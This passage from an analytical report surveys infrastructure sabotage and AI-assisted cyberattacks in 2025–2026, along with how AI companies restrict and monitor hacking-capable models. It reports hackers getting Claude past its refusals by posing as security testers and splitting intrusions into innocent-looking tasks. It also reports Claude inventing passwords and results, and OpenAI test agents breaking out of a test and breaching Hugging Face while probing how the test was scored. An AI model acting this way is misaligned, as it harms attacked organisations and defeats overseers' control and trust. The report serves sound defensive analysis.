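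Reporting habits also affect the trend. Reported incidents in the western part of the North American grid rose from 107 in 2023 to 220 in 2024, but WECC's *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025) attributes most of the increase to one organisation that reported many more minor events. Far less than 1 per cent of the 2024 incidents fell into the most serious class of the industry's severity ranking. The national figures show that trespass and theft are common at electrical sites, but they can't show how often someone tries to cause a blackout.

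Humpal searched terrorism databases, government reports and court cases for extremist attacks and plots against American infrastructure from 1970 to July 2025, and found 194. Environmental and animal-rights extremists were responsible for 142, and far-right and anti-government extremists for 52. Thirty-eight of the 194 date from 2020 or later, about seven a year.

This total includes attacks on railways, pipelines and some commercial sites such as a ski resort, so attacks on the grid are only part of it. It also misses plots that nobody discovered, and older plots are less likely to have left a public record. Humpal's rules require evidence of an ideological motive, yet his account of recent years also discusses Moore County, where the motive is unknown, and the Tacoma burglars, who had no ideological motive. Even if the true number were several times higher, it would be small for a country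 of more than 300 million people.

### Why are there so few?

Attacks like these seem to need little skill. Greenwood and Crahan were careless enough for the FBI to trace them through their phones, but they still blacked out thousands of homes. Causing a long outage may take more knowledge, but a very large number of people have the basic means to damage electrical equipment.

If so, the most natural explanation for the rarity of attacks is that few people want to carry them out. As a rough guess, 100 million American adults are physically able to attack some piece of infrastructure. Seven cases a year would then be one for every 14 million of them. That rate is far below the one-in-a-million chance used as an example in the first section, although that example had no time limit. Even at this rate, by the same formula, a group of ten million people would have about an even chance of producing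 at least one case in any given year.

The motives in the known cases also suggest the wish for destruction is rare. The environmental extremists who account for most of Humpal's cases generally attacked empty buildings at night and tried not to hurt anyone. The Tacoma men wanted money. People who want to kill can do it more directly, and members of groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, would probably have seen a local blackout as a poor substitute for killing.

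However, people can be paid to commit sabotage. Rommel told reporters that Russian intelligence increasingly uses helpers in Germany who need no training, cost little and can reveal little if the police catch them. In one such case, a Munich court sentenced a man to six years in prison in 2025 for planning sabotage on railway lines that carried military goods. A state can recruit people who would never have thought of sabotage themselves, so the number of committed extremists is not an upper limit on the number of possible attackers.

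Police are good at catching plotters who talk, but someone who acts alone or with trusted friends, and keeps quiet, has a fair chance of getting away with it. Police broke up the Baltimore plot and a neo-Nazi cell in Ohio that planned to attack the grid in 2020. In the 2000s the FBI's Operation Backfire solved more than 40 crimes by environmental extremists, after one member of their network agreed to record the others. The suspect in Germany apparently gave himself away with a letter. But nobody has been convicted of the Metcalf or Moore County shootings, or of either Berlin fire.

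Some imitators followed these unsolved cases. Humpal counts more far-right plots after Metcalf than before, and the second Berlin fire came four months after the first. But there was no wave of successful attacks, although we would expect one if many people wanted to black out cities and only the fear of arrest held them back. Informants and accomplices mainly explain why the most ambitious plans fail, since an attack on five substations generally needs several people, and each of them is another chance for the police to find out.

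The damage stays limited mostly because the grid can often lose a major piece of equipment without cutting anyone off, as at Metcalf and in Germany in September 2026. If an attack does cut people off, the outage usually covers a district or a county, and crews can repair or bypass the damage in days. Berlin brought in about 40 soldiers and paid for hotel rooms, and most of the city carried on as normal. These limits might discourage someone who hopes to bring down society, but only if he knows about them. Russell and Clendaniel believed their attack would cascade. Nobody can say for certain they were wrong, but no physical attack by a small group has yet caused a failure on that scale.

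### What an AI assistant could change

An AI system with no safeguards could explain how a grid works, collect scattered information and help plan an attack. A German energy industry group already wants the law changed to keep technical details of power stations and other infrastructure out of public view, and an assistant that can search and summarise makes that concern more serious. Such an assistant might make some careless attackers competent. But extremist networks have shared instructions for more than a decade and attacks have stayed rare, so better information alone would probably not lead to many more attacks.

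The effect on secrecy could matter more. Someone who gets advice from software has less reason to ask other people, and so is less likely to confide in an informant. In the Baltimore plot, an AI assistant could have taken over part of Russell's role as planner, but he would still have needed Clendaniel to go to the substations. An attack on several places at once would still take several people. If the assistant runs on a company's servers, the company can look for signs of such planning and the police can ask for any saved conversations, much as they used phone records in Tacoma. They can do neither if the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

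AI would do little to remove the other barriers. It would not make an attacker's target more important to the grid or stop engineers from repairing it. Nor would it give most people a reason to want a blackout, though a chatbot that flattered angry users might push a few of them closer to an attack. The means of physical sabotage are already common, so AI can't give them to many more people. AI could make a much larger difference to malware attacks, because the necessary skill is scarce and one person can reach thousands of machines without leaving home.

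## AI in real attacks, 2025 and 2026

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no public case of an attacker using AI. By November 2026 the FBI was warning organisations worldwide about a free hacking tool that runs on commercial AI models. Most public information about such attacks comes from AI companies, security companies and governments, which rarely publish enough for others to check their claims.

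### A spying operation run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its Claude models to break into organisations' networks. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and warning victims.

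The hackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs. They built a framework around it that split each intrusion into small technical tasks. Claude is trained to refuse to help with crimes, so the hackers claimed to work for security firms testing clients' defences and gave it tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Most of the hackers' other tools were free ones that security testers use every day.

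Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical" work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps: attacking a flaw Claude had found, using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

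That percentage measures labour, not uplift. Ordinary scanning software also makes thousands of checks that nobody would make by hand. To judge uplift, we would need to know how many of the 30 targets the same hackers could have broken into without Claude, and Anthropic doesn't estimate this. A well-funded state group could probably have hired people to do much of the work.

Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as discoveries. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

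Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the internet addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders use to look for the same intruder. Dan Tentler, of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic also gave no evidence for blaming China, and it had to correct its announcement's false claim of thousands of requests per second.

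Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it sells AI for defence and its report ends by recommending it. But the company also disclosed embarrassing details, including the temporary failure of its safeguards and the invented passwords. Its general account is therefore probably right, although outsiders can't check the percentage.

### Extortion with the same tool

Anthropic had already described a criminal case in an August 2025 threat report. Over about a month, someone used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and then threatened to publish it. Claude analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and it wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal first got in through compromised VPNs, which staff use to log in remotely. People directed this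 operation much more closely than the later Chinese one.

Seventeen victims in a month is a lot for one operation. The French security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 7,100 extortion incidents and 114 active groups in 2025, according to a summary of a Financial Times article by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. That is an average of about five incidents a month per group, although the largest gangs must carry out many more.

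AI's help with ransom demands may matter more in the long run than its help with break-ins. Criminals have avoided worms partly because negotiating with thousands of small victims takes so much work. Software that reads each victim's accounts and writes each ransom letter would make small victims more profitable. No gang is publicly known to have done this on the scale of a worm.

### Industrial controllers in the United States

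In April 2026, six American agencies warned about attacks on programmable logic controllers. The United States and Iran had been at war since February, and hackers affiliated with Iran had been getting into controllers made by Rockwell Automation since March. They manipulated the displays operators use to monitor equipment, and some victims suffered disruption and lost money, according to *Cyber Operations* (2026). The targets included government facilities, water systems and energy companies. Intertec Systems' *Iran-linked Shahid Kaveh Group targets UAE and GCC energy sector ICS/SCADA systems* identifies the hackers as Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but it is a technology company's summary and weak evidence of who they were.

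In July the agencies extended the warning to controllers from several other manufacturers. In early August dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian hackers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). It is unclear whether Iran's leaders ordered these intrusions. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* points out that the war had damaged the government's communications and that Iran had decentralised its command, so middle-ranking operators may have acted on their own. If so, some attacks attributed to states reflect the wishes of a small number of people.

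The April warning was about controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. AI became the main concern on 19 August, when five agencies issued advisory AA26-231A. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) warns that hackers are using AI to write attack scripts for a family of controllers common in factories, power plants and waterworks. The scripts exploit published flaws and weak or factory-set passwords, and they look like legitimate monitoring software. The agencies think AI has "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time this takes.

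The agencies describe the activity as reconnaissance and preparation. The hackers read data from controllers to learn about the sites and tested their scripts on particular controller models. They also changed some data, which the agencies think may have been a test or preparation for later sabotage. The advisory lists possible consequences, including damaged equipment and disabled safety systems, but reports no case in which the scripts stopped a process or broke a machine. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also distinguishes the activity from confirmed destructive attacks.

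The agencies didn't explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. They also named no group or country, but because the warning came two weeks after the intrusions at water utilities, readers could easily assume that Iran was responsible for both.

Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". He thinks sabotage takes little effort once the reconnaissance is done. That seems right for crude sabotage, since the hackers at the small Polish heating plant only had to stop its controllers and change the passwords. Lasting damage is harder, as Sandworm found in Kyiv in 2016.

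### ARTEX

In July 2026 a developer using the name "Autumn-27" published a penetration-testing framework called ARTEX on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Such frameworks are meant to test a network's defences by trying to break in. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and several AI agents divide up the work of finding weaknesses, exploiting them and taking data. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so it connects to models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

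The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Malicious users had been using it since at least August, and some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. The FBI found that these users mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash versions, which showed no visible safeguards when a user described the job as penetration testing. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

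iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes four campaigns:

| Campaign | Who was responsible | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of ConnectWise, a software supplier | A China-aligned group, according to Microsoft | More than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems | At least 162 compromised |
| International espionage | Vapor Panda, a Chinese group, according to the security company CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
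| South Korean banks | An unnamed Chinese-speaking attacker, who also used Claude Code | Three banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| South Korean gang | Seven suspects, whom police arrested | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen |

At least 7 per cent of the attempts on ConnectWise's customers succeeded, as did at least 4.5 per cent of Vapor Panda's attempts. These rates are low, but that matters much less when software carries out the attacks. Brundage and colleagues expected that attackers would no longer have to choose between attacking many targets and attacking a few carefully, and ARTEX partly removes that trade-off. The ConnectWise figure needs some caution, because the hackers had already broken into the company and could use its credentials to approach its customers. Sandworm gained a similar advantage without AI in 2017, through M.E.Doc.

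The FBI reported 2,250 attempts, not 2,250 breaches, as IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out. The alert doesn't name any hospital or government department that attackers breached with ARTEX. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count would miss private installations.

Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents, probably run through ARTEX, searching for other people's passwords to commercial AI services. The attackers then used the stolen accounts to pay for more searches. An AI company can close an abusive account, but that does little to stop attackers who have a supply of stolen ones. Amazon could not confirm the successes that the agents reported against other systems, and these reports may be false, since Claude invented results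 in 2025.

### The European Commission

On 22 October 2026, the European Commission detected an attack on its systems. It said nothing publicly until 19 November, when the news outlet Politico reported the attack. That day a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called it an "AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He would not name the tool, but Politico reported that it was ARTEX. The EU institutions' computer emergency team, CERT-EU, had warned two weeks before Politico's report of similar activity against EU bodies that "highly likely" involved ARTEX.

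"AI generated" could mean that agents carried out the whole intrusion, or only that someone used AI to find a flaw. Regnier's other remarks don't make clear which. He told reporters that people can misuse AI tools to detect vulnerabilities and that "this was done with AI tools", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline*.

The Commission caused at least part of the disruption itself by taking several applications offline as a precaution. Politico reported that they included the systems for payslips and medical reimbursements. According to The Paypers' *EU Commission confirms AI-driven cyberattack*, Politico also reported that the disruption lasted ten days. Regnier had no evidence of a data breach affecting staff "as a whole", so the hackers may still have taken some employees' data. He knew of no ransom demand and declined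 to say who was responsible.

### French supermarket refrigerators

On the night of 11 October, hackers heated refrigerators and freezers in supermarkets across France. They hit about 700 sites, including butchers' shops and food factories, and at least 15 fires broke out, according to The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*. The manager of one supermarket in Normandy found freezers at 40 degrees Celsius and threw away €3,000 worth of food, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. If every site had lost as much, the spoiled food would have totalled about €2.1 million. One supermarket owner estimated the total cost at tens of millions, which would have to include much more than food losses of this size.

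The hackers got in through central controllers that shops had connected to the internet so contractors could monitor temperatures, and started defrost cycles that did not end. Security experts thought the attack looked easy to carry out. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, told the news agency AFP that most of the affected devices were old models that no longer received updates, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026).

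The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, said the hackers had also disabled the alarms that should have sounded as the temperature rose, according to the Chinese-language World Journal. This is good evidence that they meant to ruin the food, which makes the attack a clearer case of deliberate destruction than almost any of the worms of 1999 to 2004.

On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh. Its investigators cited the hackers' servers, similarities to the unit's other attacks and traces of Farsi. They also alleged that the unit had attacked several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects", according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). Iran rejected the accusation as baseless. That month a second wave of attacks hit more than 100 sites across Europe and some refrigerators used by French blood banks, whose staff had to move blood to other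 units.

Nobody has published evidence that these hackers used AI. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* noted in October that this was unconfirmed. On 12 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in Washington, "That was a Chinese model". The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model* reports no evidence for the claim, and Bessent put the number of shops at 150. Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* quotes a Chinese academic's objection that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has an interest in the matter, but the objection is fair. American intelligence agencies may know more than they have published. For now, the attack is evidence about motive and badly protected equipment, and it would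 be a mistake to count it as an AI attack.

### Two incidents without a malicious actor

In November, outages blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries, stopped air traffic across the United States and disrupted a classified network at the NSA. American officials blamed rushed software updates, according to Antena 3, though many people had suspected hackers. AI may have contributed indirectly, because AI models now help researchers find flaws faster than IT departments can safely fix them. Visa and JPMorgan found no evidence of a cyberattack, The Paypers reports, although a ransomware gang claimed to have caused outages at both companies.

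In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. No one at OpenAI had asked for the attack, so it was a failure of control over AI rather than a case of malicious use. It is evidence of what such agents can do, but not of how many people want to use them for harm.

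### What has AI changed so far?

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for thinking about AI and critical infrastructure in *SoK*. They expect AI to lower attackers' costs, increase the number of attackers and leave defenders less time to respond. The published cases best support the last of these predictions.

Going from choosing a target to privileged access in three hours is fast compared with the months Sandworm spent preparing the 2015 blackout. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because privileged access to an office network is only the beginning of an attack on a substation. But speed matters a great deal in attacks on ordinary networks, whose owners are often slow to install patches. If software can turn a published flaw into a working attack within hours, those networks are exposed for almost all of the delay.

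The evidence is more mixed on whether AI helps less skilled attackers. The FBI thinks ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. Brett Leatherman, a senior FBI cyber official, said that AI gives "midtier actors" the capabilities of a state, according to GovCIO Media's *FBI scales defensive AI to strengthen cybersecurity operations*. Yet several of the best-documented users of AI are state-backed groups that could already break into networks. The South Korean gang may be a better example of what AI does for less capable people, but we would need to know what its members could do before they had ARTEX.

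Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry in 2017, thinks that most criminals use AI for phishing, to trick people into handing over their passwords. He sees little reason for them to spend time and money on zero-days when phishing gets them in for free. The FBI's complaint figures also point towards fraud. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, and PYMNTS reports that the FBI put losses from AI-driven scams at $893 million. Victims often can't tell whether a swindler used AI, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

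Extortion has grown only slightly faster in 2026 than in the previous five years, whereas we might expect a sudden jump if AI had brought in many new attackers. Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 incidents in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, an average increase of 36 per cent a year. It counted 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace the year's total would be 10,000, or 41 per cent more than in 2025. Orange attributes the earlier rise to causes such as cryptocurrency and more professional criminals. Its researchers say some of the 2026 attacks may have involved AI tools, but none was an automated attack run by AI.

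These figures stop in September, about two months after ARTEX appeared, so they can't rule out a change that has only just begun. They also cover only extortion, not espionage or sabotage. But they make it unlikely that AI had already greatly changed the number of extortion attacks by the middle of 2026.

Judging by public evidence, the severity of attacks has changed least. The known ARTEX campaigns stole data or gained access to networks, and the scripts for Siemens controllers have caused no confirmed damage. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of the wiper, but wipers are fairly simple programs, and hackers had been writing them without AI for years. The refrigerator attacks did more visible physical damage than any case with confirmed AI use.

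None of these attacks was a worm, although AI tools might give amateurs back some of the ability they lost after 2004. The absence of worms is only weak evidence that motives have changed too, because ARTEX had been available for just four months when the FBI issued its alert, and breaking into networks one by one is different from writing a program that spreads by itself. The evidence would be much stronger if capable tools stayed widely available for several years and no amateur released a destructive worm.

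### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present crime?

Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, thinks the threat is less serious than people like to imagine but worse than most realise. Antena 3 counts him among many security specialists who believe AI executives' talk of catastrophe distracts from the crime and cyberwarfare that AI already assists. He believes defenders could win but doesn't expect them to.

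Sabotaging industrial equipment used to require rare expertise and long preparation. The United States and Israel spent years on Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges in about 2009, and built a physical copy of the Iranian equipment to test it on. Lee says that hackers can now have a language model read equipment manuals and study past accidents for them. He adds that owners have often protected such equipment poorly because attacking it was so difficult.

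The people he disagrees with include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, thinks AI-powered attacks on power, banking, internet or water systems are plausible within a year, and he advises people to prepare for two weeks of disruption. Tom's Guide notes that he has given no evidence for the one-year timeline.

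Both men's warnings suggest a reply to Lee, though neither man was offering one. Crime figures record what attackers did with the models of the past year or two. If models improve quickly, a small number of serious attacks now is weak evidence that there will be few next year. Utilities can't replace thousands of old controllers within weeks of the danger becoming obvious, so anyone who waits for a catastrophe to appear in the statistics will act too late.

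This is a good argument for preparing early, but it is weak evidence for any particular date. Lee has the stronger case about what has happened so far. Both sides also have commercial interests, since Dragos protects industrial equipment and Anthropic sells AI models. Amodei's forecast at least has a deadline, between March and September 2027.

The two concerns compete mainly for attention, because some of the same defences address both. Taking controllers off the internet and changing factory-set passwords would help against Iranian hackers, a gang with ARTEX or a swarm of agents. Slowing AI development, which Amodei also wants, might reduce the risk from future models, but it would not protect a waterworks that hackers can already get into with their current tools.

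## Restricted release of Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, seven months before the FBI's alert about ARTEX, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The company thought the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and found nearly all of them without human guidance.

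Anthropic described three cases for which fixes already existed. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to the machine. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of a machine.

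The OpenBSD flaw only crashes machines, and the Linux attack requires an account on the target machine, so neither is comparable to EternalBlue. But Anthropic withheld the details of many other flaws until the software's makers could fix them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether any of them could be made into an elite exploit.

Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and thought some might be less careful. It set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*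 (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that they included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications.

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Checking them, reporting them and writing patches was now slower than finding them. The new patches will help only if system owners install them faster than they did before WannaCry.

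### A test without defenders

Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound formidable, so an outside test is stronger evidence. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes one in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Its researchers built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. They estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

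In May a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from three to six could easily be luck, because two equally good versions with nine successes in twenty runs between them would differ by at least this much about 37 per cent of the time. A better sign of progress is that the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated site with industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. In April the model had got stuck on that network's ordinary computers.

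Real attacks are harder than the simulated ones. The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked security software that companies often use. The missing defences include the kind of alarm that stopped the wiper at the larger Polish plant. Setting off alarms also had no consequences for the model, and the researchers had given it access to the network and told it to attack. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

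That result is still worrying, because many real networks are small and weakly defended. A state that wants to hit one particular power company may be deterred by a 30 per cent success rate, but a criminal usually doesn't care which company pays. If he attacked ten networks like the simulated one, his chance of taking over at least one would be 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 per cent.

The institute has also shortened its estimate of how long AI's cyber abilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, though it is unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

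### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers checked for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, an older, weaker model answered instead. Claude Mythos 5 had no such block on cybersecurity, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

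In April, outsiders could not use the model at all. From June, anyone with an account could use it as Fable, which differed from Mythos only in its safeguards. Someone who got around all of Fable's cyber safeguards would have something close to Mythos.

Fable 5.2, the latest version, came out in November. It blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

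### OpenAI's release of Astra

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement in a different way. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in a model it was still developing, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the top level in the company's risk framework. A model reaches this level if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that the model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to meet this definition.

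OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built an exploit that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page file. Halstead and Righetti would not call this an elite exploit, because someone has to open the file, but an emailed link could be enough to get people to do that. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system, starting from an ordinary account.

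OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It began releasing the model in early September but limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. More defenders were to get access to those abilities later through Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defence.

### Who may use the models

Each company decides who may use its model, makes the model refuse some requests, monitors its use, and guards its weights. The access rules have changed most since April. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now offers Mythos and other models at three levels of access.

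| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

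Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want to write exploits must also provide evidence of their security work and confirm that they run background checks on their staff. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for the Specialized level. All three levels forbid extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data or devices.

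A model that about 50 organisations could use in April now has successors that independent researchers can apply to use if they have a passport and a paid account. They get access to fewer abilities than professional testing firms do, but this is much closer to a public release than Glasswing was.

Identity checks would probably have deterred most of the people who wrote worms between 1999 and 2004. Sven Jaschan and Onel de Guzman hid their names, and someone who has shown a company his passport can expect the police to come looking for him if his worm is found. The checks would do less to stop insiders, since Harold Martin had passed the American government's security checks before he allegedly took home the NSA's hacking tools.

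A capable state group can also avoid the checks by breaking into a company that already has access, much as Sandworm used M.E.Doc to reach Ukrainian firms. Anthropic tries to prevent this by requiring organisations at the two higher levels to use phishing-resistant logins and devices that they control. These rules should also help against criminals who search for other people's AI accounts, as ARTEX users did.

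### What the models refuse and what the companies monitor

Refusals work best against people with little skill or patience. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5 per cent got past the model's own training. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who made ten would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. In practice the attempts aren't independent, and a classifier may block requests that the model doesn't refuse.

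The company can also detect repeated attempts. OpenAI's systems apply stricter limits to accounts that seem risky and check for misuse across several conversations. Anthropic keeps records of requests to Fable and Mythos for 30 days so that it can find attacks spread over many requests. Some businesses are exempt from this rule, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic is testing automated monitoring of records in a customer's own systems.

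Monitoring helps most against slow attackers. The hackers who used Claude for spying in 2025 gave it tasks that each looked legitimate, but a system that analyzes the tasks together is more likely to detect an intrusion. The month-long extortion campaign would have given a reviewer plenty of time to notice it, and Sandworm would have left an even longer record if it had used a model like this to prepare its 2015 blackout. Monitoring is much less useful once someone has finished a worm, since closing the account of WannaCry's makers, for example, would not have stopped it.

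None of these controls would have prevented the arson in Berlin or the shootings in Moore County, where the attackers needed no AI. They would probably have made little difference to the attacks on the French refrigerators and the Polish wind farms, since the hackers got in through exposed controllers and firewalls with weak protection. Restricting the strongest models prevents only attacks that someone could not carry out with a weaker model.

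### Protecting the weights

If someone steals the weights, he can run the model on his own computers, where the company cannot refuse or monitor anything. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 ways to attempt such a theft, including hacking, bribery and physical break-ins. They proposed five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable kind of thief:

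1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal gangs and insiders;
4. the ordinary operations of leading state hacking groups;
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Jaschan would have been at the lowest level, the makers of Conficker at about the third, and Sandworm perhaps at the fourth. RAND's researchers thought that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. They recommended keeping copies of the weights in as few places as possible, limiting how many people have access to them, and planning for dishonest employees.

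The NSA's experience supports this pessimism, because the agency lost its tools despite having far more practice at keeping secrets than any AI company. But the weights of a large model take up vastly more space than EternalBlue, which a contractor could have carried home on a memory stick. A company that limits how much data can leave its servers therefore has a fair chance of noticing the theft while the weights are still being copied out.

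A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything. In distillation, someone trains a new model on a large number of another model's answers, and the new model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic says this happens to Claude on an industrial scale. It reported that the techniques now in Fable 5.2 reduced the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

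### Two known failures

A handful of people from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, despite Project Glasswing's access rules, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), which also relied on Bloomberg, one of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and the group still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

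The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, just as the creator of EternalRocks had powerful tools but did no damage with them. Still, if curious amateurs could get in within a day, a state's hackers probably could have too. The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access, which the NSA could not do with its leaked tools in 2017.

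The second failure may have been less serious, but it had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of it. On 12 June, three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable and Mythos for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

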